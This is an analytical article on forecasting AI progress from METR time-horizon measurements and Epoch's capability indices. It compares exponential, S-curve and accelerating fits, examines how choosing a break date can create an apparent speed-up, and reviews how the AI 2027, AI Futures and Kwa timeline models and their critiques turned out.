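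The proof covers a simplified model, in which capability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points. Before the first turning point, all the factors grow and the total rises fastest. Each turning point removes about one factor's growth, until the last factor levels off. Growth in this model can only slow down, which doesn't match METR's finding of a shorter doubling time in recent years. Growth in the fitted model can speed up when reasoning arrives, because reasoning adds a new multiplier. The fit puts the base model's turning point in November 2024 and reasoning's in June 2026.

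A later version of the paper, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### What later models showed

The simple S-curve failed quickly. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. That was already above the curve's ceiling, although the lower end of the estimate's interval was below two hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, now estimated at about 12 hours.

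Part of the gap comes from METR's new task suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about six hours, only slightly above the lower limit for Opus 4.6. The 27-hour horizons of November 2026 are more than four times that adjusted ceiling, a difference too large for the change of tasks to explain.

The two-technology model is harder to judge, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then level off. METR's long-run line, with a 207-day doubling time and a one-month horizon in mid-2029, gives about four hours for July 2026. Measured horizons had passed four hours by February, so both projections were too low. Growth could still level off later, at a much higher horizon than either S-curve gave.

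Scores on any test with a maximum level off as models approach it, whether or not AI itself is slowing. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four benchmarks scored from 0% to 100%. An exponential fitted to one of them, GDPval, doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March 2026, so it would have passed 100% in late April. The post is right that an exponential can't describe such scores for long, but it goes too far in treating their S-shape as evidence of a slowdown in AI itself.

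### How likely is a change of curve?

If past data can't determine which curve is right, a forecaster needs some other reason to expect growth to change. *METR Time Horizons* gave such a reason in early 2026. It argued that growth had sped up to about tenfold a year while developers expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

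The blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the June 2025 turning point among several predictions of levelling off that came too early. For a forecaster with no model of the causes, it recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it changes within the next s years is

s / (T + s)

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Dating the AI trend from 2019 gives T = 7 and a 22% chance of a change within two years, while dating it from the 2024 speed-up gives T = 2 and a 50% chance. The rule covers any change in the trend's shape, so part of each probability is the chance of further acceleration.

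The trend is less likely to change before a near threshold is reached. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 27 hours to METR's one-month threshold of 167 hours takes about nine and a half months. Under the rule, the chance that the trend changes before then is 10% if the trend began in 2019 and 28% if it began in 2024.

The curve could also bend because of the tasks, even if AI kept improving at the same pace. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may rise unevenly again on tasks longer than today's. With steady gains in ability, a 167-hour horizon would arrive in about five months if each doubling of task length above 27 hours added half as much difficulty as before, and in 19 months if it added twice as much.

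## Did progress speed up in 2024, or does the measurement make it look so?

Even with the curve and the task suite fixed, the forecast date depends on the year the fitted line begins. In January 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table shows the date when the horizon would reach one month (167 hours) at each of these rates. Every row starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, whose estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes is 4.97 doublings short of one month.

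| Models in the fit | Doubling time | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The dates span almost a year and a half. METR's older suite gave doubling times in the same order (196, 165 and 109 days), so the January revision made the recent trend steeper but didn't create the difference.

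METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days in the fit since 2023. On the older suite, the interval for the fit since 2019 was 162 to 223 days. METR gave no interval for the fit since 2024, but the formula for a slope's variance gives a rough one. If models come out at a steady rate, the variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the time covered. Cutting the record from 32 months to 21 therefore nearly doubles the slope's standard error, which gives an interval of about 70 to 120 days. The fits since 2023 and since 2024 could thus describe the same pace, but a doubling time of 196 days is hard to reconcile with either.

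The starting year matters because progress before 2024 was uneven. On METR's older suite, the horizon rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 a year later, doubling every 115 days. Progress then stalled. On the current suite, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore starts at the end of that pause and includes the recovery.

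Even the pace within 2024 depends on which model the count starts from. On the older suite, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a similar doubling time for 2024, 185 days, and 135 days for 2025. But if the count starts with Claude 3 Opus, a slightly weaker model from the end of February 2024 with a horizon of 6.4 minutes, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months.

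### Break dates chosen after seeing the data

A forecaster who suspects a speed-up can fit one line before a chosen date and another after it, then compare the slopes. If the forecaster chose the date beforehand, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors would arise by chance only 5% of the time. Usually, though, people look at the chart first and put the break where the bend looks sharpest, which amounts to trying many dates and keeping the most impressive result. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one false alarm is

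1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Neighboring break dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower. In standard econometric tables, the significance threshold still rises to about three standard errors when the search covers the middle 70% of a long record.

Whether public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show an acceleration can depend on the date chosen to split the data. In Epoch AI's data, the highest score rose at 15 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). If the split is moved two months later, to GPT-5 Pro, the rates become 13 points a year before it and 18 after.

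The same caution applies to a further speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives a range for the new pace of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

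Anthropic's public models did speed up on Epoch's index, from 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. Much of this speed-up was catching up, because Anthropic had fallen about three points behind the leading model by September 2025 and then retook the lead. Over the same two periods, the best model from any company gained 15 and then 18 points a year.

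The 2024 break has better support. It coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, a known change in training. Kwa and colleagues had also measured a faster pace for 2024 models in their original paper, so later models are a fair test of that finding. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon on the current suite rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. Two noisy endpoints give only a rough estimate of the rate, but the fast pace continued after the original paper reported it.

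### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a more systematic test. It asked which curves would have predicted later models best, on four measures of capability:

| Measure | What goes into it | First forecast uses data up to | Speed-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 added to extend the record to March 2022 | June 2024 | Yes |
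| METR's 50% time horizon | Logarithms of the horizons on the January 2026 suite | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning problems with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | No |

Epoch built the mathematics and WeirdML indices with item response theory.

It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first model.

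| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + b·t |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² |
| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) |

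For time horizons, y is already a logarithm, so the straight line means exponential growth in hours and the exponential curve means double-exponential growth. A program used the Bayesian information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters, to determine whether the piecewise line should include a break.

Epoch compared the curves with an expanding-window test. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For each cutoff, it calculated the root-mean-square error for the next model and for the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having chosen six months in advance as the main measure. The test penalizes a curve that fits old data closely but predicts later scores badly, which an ordinary measure of fit would miss.

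Epoch also tested four versions of the data, and the broad conclusions were the same in all of them. The first included only record-setting models, and the second included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third gave every day the record score as of that day. The fourth drew a straight line between successive records, so that a burst of small releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

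On three of the measures, the data since 2023 showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The model that predicted best across those three had a separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-time jump and then a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch could not determine a growth rate, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split. To test how secure the ranking was, it dropped single models, or blocks containing a tenth of the data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. On each measure, that set included curves with very different forecasts. Reasoning models keep improving at a constant rate under the split, for example, whereas a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a finite date.

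The test also has less data than the number of curves and cutoffs suggests. There are fewer than four separate six-month periods between June 2024 and April 2026, and the earliest fits use only four or five observations. Using an expanding window doesn't remove hindsight from the choice of curves. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had no reason to fit a separate line to reasoning models, because none had come out. The three positive results overlap, since the mathematics index uses some of the same kinds of test as the capabilities index. These results are good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 fails, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

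### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch has since estimated that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models.

Non-reasoning models, which make up the slower line, improved unevenly. Their top score was 126.2 in March 2023, with GPT-4, and had reached only 126.5 by the end of February 2024, with Claude 3 Opus. A year later GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, a gain of 11 points, which is not far below the pace of reasoning models. The 90% intervals for the GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scores are six to nine points wide, so the pause between them may be partly noise.

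If the pause was real, the speed-up began before the first reasoning model and had more than one cause. The later non-reasoning models suggest that growth would fall to about 11 points a year once reasoning training stops improving. A forecaster who attributes the whole speed-up to that training may expect a fall to 6. Epoch notes that "reasoning" is an imperfect label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more computing power per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

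### An easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The choice of tasks could also make the line steeper. If the longest tasks in some range are barely harder than the shortest, a small gain in ability will take a model from the bottom of that range to the top, and its time horizon will rise sharply.

The range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises, is such a stretch. In their fuller statistical model,

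log-odds of success = α − β·θ

where α is an AI model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is the same for every AI model. The difficulty has three parts:

θ = f(log₂ of human time) + effect of the task's family + the task's own deviation

In METR's standard analysis, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed it to be any smooth curve that never falls, and the fitted curve was close to straight outside the flat stretch. To check that they weren't fitting noise, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their curve scored better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

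The leading models entered the flat stretch by March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, and left it around the end of 2024. On the older suite, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 29 minutes in October 2024, and o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December. The 2024 speed-up therefore happened largely within the flat stretch. On the current suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in just over nine months, doubling every 80 days.

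From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the leading models moved through the range of easy tasks, the time horizon doubled only every 174 days, including the pause. It then doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when the leading models were already past that range. If easy tasks had caused the speed-up, growth should have slowed at that point.

METR's method also gives reason to doubt that the flat stretch inflated its published trend. It uses each model's results on every task, from seconds to many hours, which limits the influence of tasks in any one range. That is probably why Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability estimates match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The flat stretch does distort what a horizon of 4 or 15 minutes means. It may also have contributed to the 89-day figure, which relies heavily on models from 2024, but it matters little for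 the pace since early 2025.

### Do the scales have equal steps?

Gregory Lewis made a more general objection in August 2026. A claim that progress sped up requires a scale on which each step is an equal gain in capability, just as each degree Celsius is an equal rise in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI has this property.

How large a gain in time horizon looks depends on the scale. The gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (from 293 to 719 minutes, on METR's corrected figures) is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 when measured in minutes, but only about a tenth of the distance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 when measured in doublings. Lewis suspects that the logarithmic scale is closer to the truth, because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, the exponential growth in time horizons reflects this pattern in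 human completion times as much as it reflects improvement in AI.

Taking logarithms doesn't settle whether progress sped up, though, because the kind of task also changes with length. Nearly all of METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while its longer ones need many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish 36% of 20-step tasks. At 97% per step, it will finish 54%. Even on the log-odds scale that these statistical models use, the gain on 20-step tasks is about 40% larger than the gain on single steps. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like faster progress when the test moves from short tasks to long ones.

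Lewis finds a bend in METR's data near that boundary, when models complete about a quarter of the suite. Something similar may have happened to Epoch's index. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The tests could therefore explain the speed-ups on both measures. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", and Epoch suggests instead that WeirdML shows no speed-up because developers haven't trained models for its format of five attempts without tools.

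Epoch's formula estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so a sharper test doesn't automatically make progress look faster. Lewis accepts this but points out that the correction works only if every benchmark's success curve has the same underlying shape. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates don't resolve his objection, because they assume that every task separates models equally sharply.

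Progress after the shift from single-step to multi-step tasks is a better reply to Lewis's argument. The shift can bend the trend while it is happening, but the trend should then settle at the slope for multi-step tasks. That later slope is more useful to a forecaster because the threshold is a month-long task with many steps. Lewis's argument therefore weakens the claim that AI research itself sped up in 2024 more than it weakens a forecast that uses the recent slope.

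A forecast also doesn't require a scale with equal steps. The date on which a model first completes half of all month-long tasks is the same whether the chart is marked in hours, doublings or index points. The choice of scale matters only because a trend may be straight on one scale and curved on another. An expanding-window test can show which scale gives the best predictions without establishing that its steps are equal. This argument is weaker for distant thresholds, because good predictions six months ahead don't show that the scale stays regular years beyond the hardest existing task.

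### METR's November 2026 tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 provided new evidence on the faster trend. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, on harder tasks with checkable answers. That is between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, close to the 113-day doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and far below the 162-day lower limit of METR's original long-run estimate.

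The longest horizon in the update, 27 hours, is weaker evidence on its own. Starting from Opus 4.5, the horizon would have reached 27 hours in June 2026 if it doubled every 89 days, in late September if every 131 days, and in February 2027 at the long-run rate of 196 days. It reached 27 hours by 20 November 2026, at least three months earlier than the long-run rate predicted. But the long-run rate would also have predicted 27 hours by that date if Opus 4.5's true horizon was above about seven and a half hours, which is well inside its confidence interval. The comparison also assumes that an hour of difficulty means the same on both sets of tasks.

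New tasks can confirm the present pace much better than they can confirm a change in 2024. GPT-4 would fail nearly all tasks hard enough to separate the models of 2026. Any comparison of progress before and after 2024 therefore has to combine results from easier and harder tasks, which is where Lewis says the distortion arises. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis left the doubling time almost unchanged, but it doesn't remove this problem because it changed the human times and kept the same tasks.

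Measurement is also getting harder at the top of the scale. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Human working time will soon stop distinguishing between strong models if they all beat the people who set the scale. METR has therefore added tasks that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

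These results concern the level of ability. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but there is no long series of comparable scores from which to calculate a doubling time. Epoch had warned in April that its three positive results came mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. The faster trend is well supported for that kind of work but untested for choosing a research direction or judging an argument.

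Records from inside companies might supply the missing evidence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times that on Google's. If a ratio of that size stayed constant, it would delay a crossing date by about five doublings without changing the slope. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations, which would matter more because it would change the slope. Over four months, however, a doubling time of 131 days gives 1.9-fold growth and one of 196 days gives 1.5-fold, so a modest change in the mix of tasks staff give AI could hide the difference.

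## How have published AI forecasts handled noisy trends, and how did they fare?

Most people who extrapolate time horizons want the date of an event, such as AI taking over the programming at an AI company. To get one, a forecaster has to estimate three things that METR's measurements don't determine: the horizon at which the event would happen, the gap between benchmark tasks and real work, and how much AI will speed up its own development in the meantime.

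A threshold that is ten times too low leaves out 3.3 doublings. This makes the forecast date almost two years too early at METR's original rate, or one year too early at the 3.6 months per doubling that METR reported in November 2026.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. A separate statistical model, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), supported its dates by predicting when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". This is a system that completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 copies of it for each of its research engineers with 5% of its computing power.

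The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's trend from March 2025, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They use a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months, as a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster one since 2024. They then add four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models than they have released.

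Jurkovic set the threshold at a horizon of 1.5 months and Lifland at ten years, both in working time. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real work, if the best engineers set the times, but raised the figure to ten years for tasks like METR's. This 20-fold increase allows for the gap between the benchmark and real work. It equals 4.3 doublings, which delay the forecast date by 19 months at 4.5 months per doubling. In a later comparison with companies' internal tasks, Naam found gaps of 33 and 41 times, so Lifland's allowance was not excessive.

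A much lower threshold is also defensible. Cotra points out that people usually split year-long software projects into pieces that take a few weeks. If that always worked, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that splitting would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Still, Lifland's ten-year threshold is 250 times as long as 80 hours, a difference of about eight doublings.

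The second method estimates the benchmark gap in pieces. It starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and adds months for each further demand of real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these demands, excluding longer tasks, add up to about 25 months of progress at the 2024 rate, while those of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch add up to 62 months.

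Only some of these estimates were based on data. Jurkovic compared METR's tidy tasks with its messier ones. On tasks under an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks in February 2025 was lower than what models had achieved on tidy tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. These lags measure part of the gap directly in calendar time and don't require choosing a threshold.

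### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth, and Jurkovic's figures were similar. In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

T · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

As n grows, dⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches T / (1 − d). If the first doubling takes 4 months and d is 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Lifland and Jurkovic used a first doubling time of 4.5 months, which raises the limit to 45 months and puts it in December 2028.

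The table shows how long it takes to get from 15 minutes to various thresholds in their simple model, before adjusting for cost, unreleased models or AI's effect on research.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
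| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

The upper end of Lifland's interval for the threshold is about 14,000 times the lower end. This uncertainty spreads the forecast dates over more than five years if the doubling time is constant, and over 13 months if the doubling time shrinks.

Errors in the estimate of the current horizon matter even less. If the true horizon in March 2025 was half the measured one, reaching a given threshold takes one more doubling at the end of the curve. For the ten-year threshold, that last doubling takes less than a month, compared with 4.5 months if the doubling time is constant.

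The assumed shrinkage matters far more. For the ten-year threshold, lowering it from 10% to 5% moves the crossing from 37 months to 51, and raising it to 15% moves the crossing to 28. The original model treated the 10% as exact. The date forecast by such a curve therefore depends little on the quantities METR measures and heavily on the shrinkage, which nobody can yet measure.

### titotal's critique and the reply

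Two months after AI 2027 came out, the blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) noted in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whether the starting time horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

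titotal also fitted the shrinking-doublings curve to METR's data and got a shrinkage of 8.4% per doubling. Another curve with three parameters fitted about equally well. By 2030, the first curve gave an infinite horizon and the second gave a few months.

titotal also did not accept the arguments that doublings in task length get easier. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes about 60% as long as going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal thought the jump between the longer tasks might be harder for AI, because it has far fewer examples of year-long jobs to learn from than of short ones.

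The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that its treatment of the curve was underdeveloped, but defends faster-than-exponential growth and gives it more weight than before. It relies on Kwa and colleagues' point that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon. Lifland, who wrote this part, supports that point by imagining human programmers running 100 times faster. If they could make 100 independent attempts at a task and recognize success, a 2% chance per attempt would give them an 87% chance overall, however long the task.

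This argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upward if AI gets that far, but not that the bend has started or that it amounts to 10% per doubling. Lifland tried to estimate the rate by first judging how hard different jumps would be, then working out what his answers implied. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks gave a d of 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. His judgments therefore imply a curve that stays nearly exponential until tasks take weeks, then bends sharply. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data poorly.

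The reply answers the nanosecond example by arguing that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This shifts the whole curve later, so starting from 15 nanoseconds, it would take about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The absurd result disappears, and measurement error in the horizon affects the forecast again. If the true horizon were half the measured one, the forecast date would be 5 months later, the length of one doubling, which is a larger shift than under a constant doubling time. But forecasters also measure the current doubling time, and if they trust that measurement, titotal's original problem returns.

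titotal also criticized a widely shared chart of the *AI 2027* prediction. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, where the model used 10%, and Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced the curve. Two people involved in the project, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, had presented new METR results that fell near the curve as weak evidence for the forecast. Since the curve wasn't the forecast, the match couldn't test it.

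### When AI speeds up its own development

Even the "exponential" version of the *AI 2027* model projects faster-than-exponential growth, because it assumes that AI accelerates AI research. Lifland's median estimates were that AI in 2025 already made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The simulation interpolated between the two.

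A bug made those middle values too high. The part of the speed multiplier above 1 was meant to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, which would make research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, so research was 3.06 times as fast at that point. Fixing this moved the median date nine months later.

titotal found the trouble by running the simulation backward. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. A check against the past thus caught an error that the model's plausible-looking future dates had hidden.

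An earlier revision had moved the date further. In May 2025, Lifland changed the model so that each further gain in software efficiency took more research effort than the last, which added 13 months to the median of the simpler method. Letting the upward bend begin gradually as horizons lengthened added five months, and allowing for uncertainty in the rate of shrinkage added one month.

The original median forecast for a superhuman coder was August 2027. The May revision moved it to February 2029, and correcting every problem that the critics titotal and Peter Johnson had found moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The 27-month shift in the median came from changes to assumptions and code, and it is about as large as the two-year range that METR got by varying tasks, runs and models.

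Lifland's own forecast was more cautious than his model's. In April 2025 he put the median at 2030 after considering factors outside the model, partly because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, which predicts when an "automated coder" able to replace an AI company's whole programming staff will arrive. The model still relies on METR's time horizons, but assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes a certain amount of effective compute instead of a certain number of months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so horizons grow more slowly if investment or hiring slows.

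With Lifland's median parameters, the older model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, assuming each doubling takes less time than the last, and the new model gave December 2031. The project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before full automation | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
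| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | 1 year later |
| Revised parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |

80% horizons grew more slowly than the old model had predicted, which accounts for 0.6 of the last year of the shift. New measurements therefore account for roughly an eighth of the total shift.

The forecast still depended heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the forecast date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034 when the doubling time was held constant instead of shrinking with each doubling. Holding it constant at the recent value of about four months gave 2030. Both alternatives were consistent with METR's data.

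Within months, the forecasts shifted back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. METR's revised task suite and the results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, both contributed to these changes.

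Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is a difference of 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The same model therefore moved his forecast through both the trend and the threshold. Both changes may be justified, but they aren't independent evidence.

Lifland told a reader that he and Kokotajlo still disagree largely because members of the AI Futures Project have different intuitions about factors outside the model. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer.

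### Forecasting from speedup instead of horizons

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project thought that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

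The uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The time remaining is

5 months × log₂( (20 − 1) / (2 − 1) ) = 21 months

Raising the threshold to 32, the full model's figure, adds only three and a half months. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore matters far less than uncertainty about the time horizon, which might be one month or ten years.

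Kokotajlo's forecast depends on the current uplift from AI, which is uncertain. He treats 1.04, a figure from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 adds 23 months to the forecast, because the gain above 1 has to double more than four times to grow from 0.04 to 1. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why the true uplift is hard to measure. Some developers refused to take part in METR's follow-up study, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they didn't want to do that work without AI, so the measured uplift is probably too low.

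One survey of Anthropic's staff found a median uplift of 1.25 among heavy users of Claude Code, and a different survey seven months later found a geometric mean of 4. Treating these figures as comparable would imply that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. The project lengthened the estimated doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

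All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the project found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for each method, and the project admits that they may have subconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had chosen the parameters.

### METR's simpler model

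METR's Thomas Kwa went further and left time horizons out. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he objects that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, the rate at which doublings get easier, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has 8 parameters instead of 33. The central one is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate:

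f = σ( v · (log(C·S) − log E) )

C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C·S is effective compute. E is the level at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads beyond that. The function σ never reaches 1, so AI never automates every task.

Software improves according to

growth rate of S = ( L / (1 − f) )^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

where L is the number of human researchers. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI automates 99% of tasks, 100 times as many people are available for each task that remains. But Kwa's range for α runs from about 0.1 to 0.35. The hundredfold increase in labor therefore speeds up software progress only 1.6 to 5 times. The exponent ζ does the same job for computing power, and β makes further improvements harder as software gets better.

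Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and it depends most on β and v. A rough calculation shows the effect of v. If AI can already automate half of the tasks, reaching 99% multiplies the odds of automation by 99, which takes a 99^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute. For Kwa's range of v, that is a thousandfold to 240 millionfold increase, which would take 2.7 to 7.5 years at his starting rates of 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power. This calculation leaves out the acceleration from AI and the later slowdown in computing power growth that his full model includes.

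Kwa's simpler model avoids the doubtful step of extrapolating time horizons to months and years, but it depends on how effective compute converts to automated work, which nobody has measured well. Kwa describes the parameter values as basically educated guesses, and he spent about 15 hours on the whole project. He wanted to test the model on earlier years but thought this impractical because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model's main advantage is that readers can see which guesses determine the date.

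### How METR's seven-month trend fared

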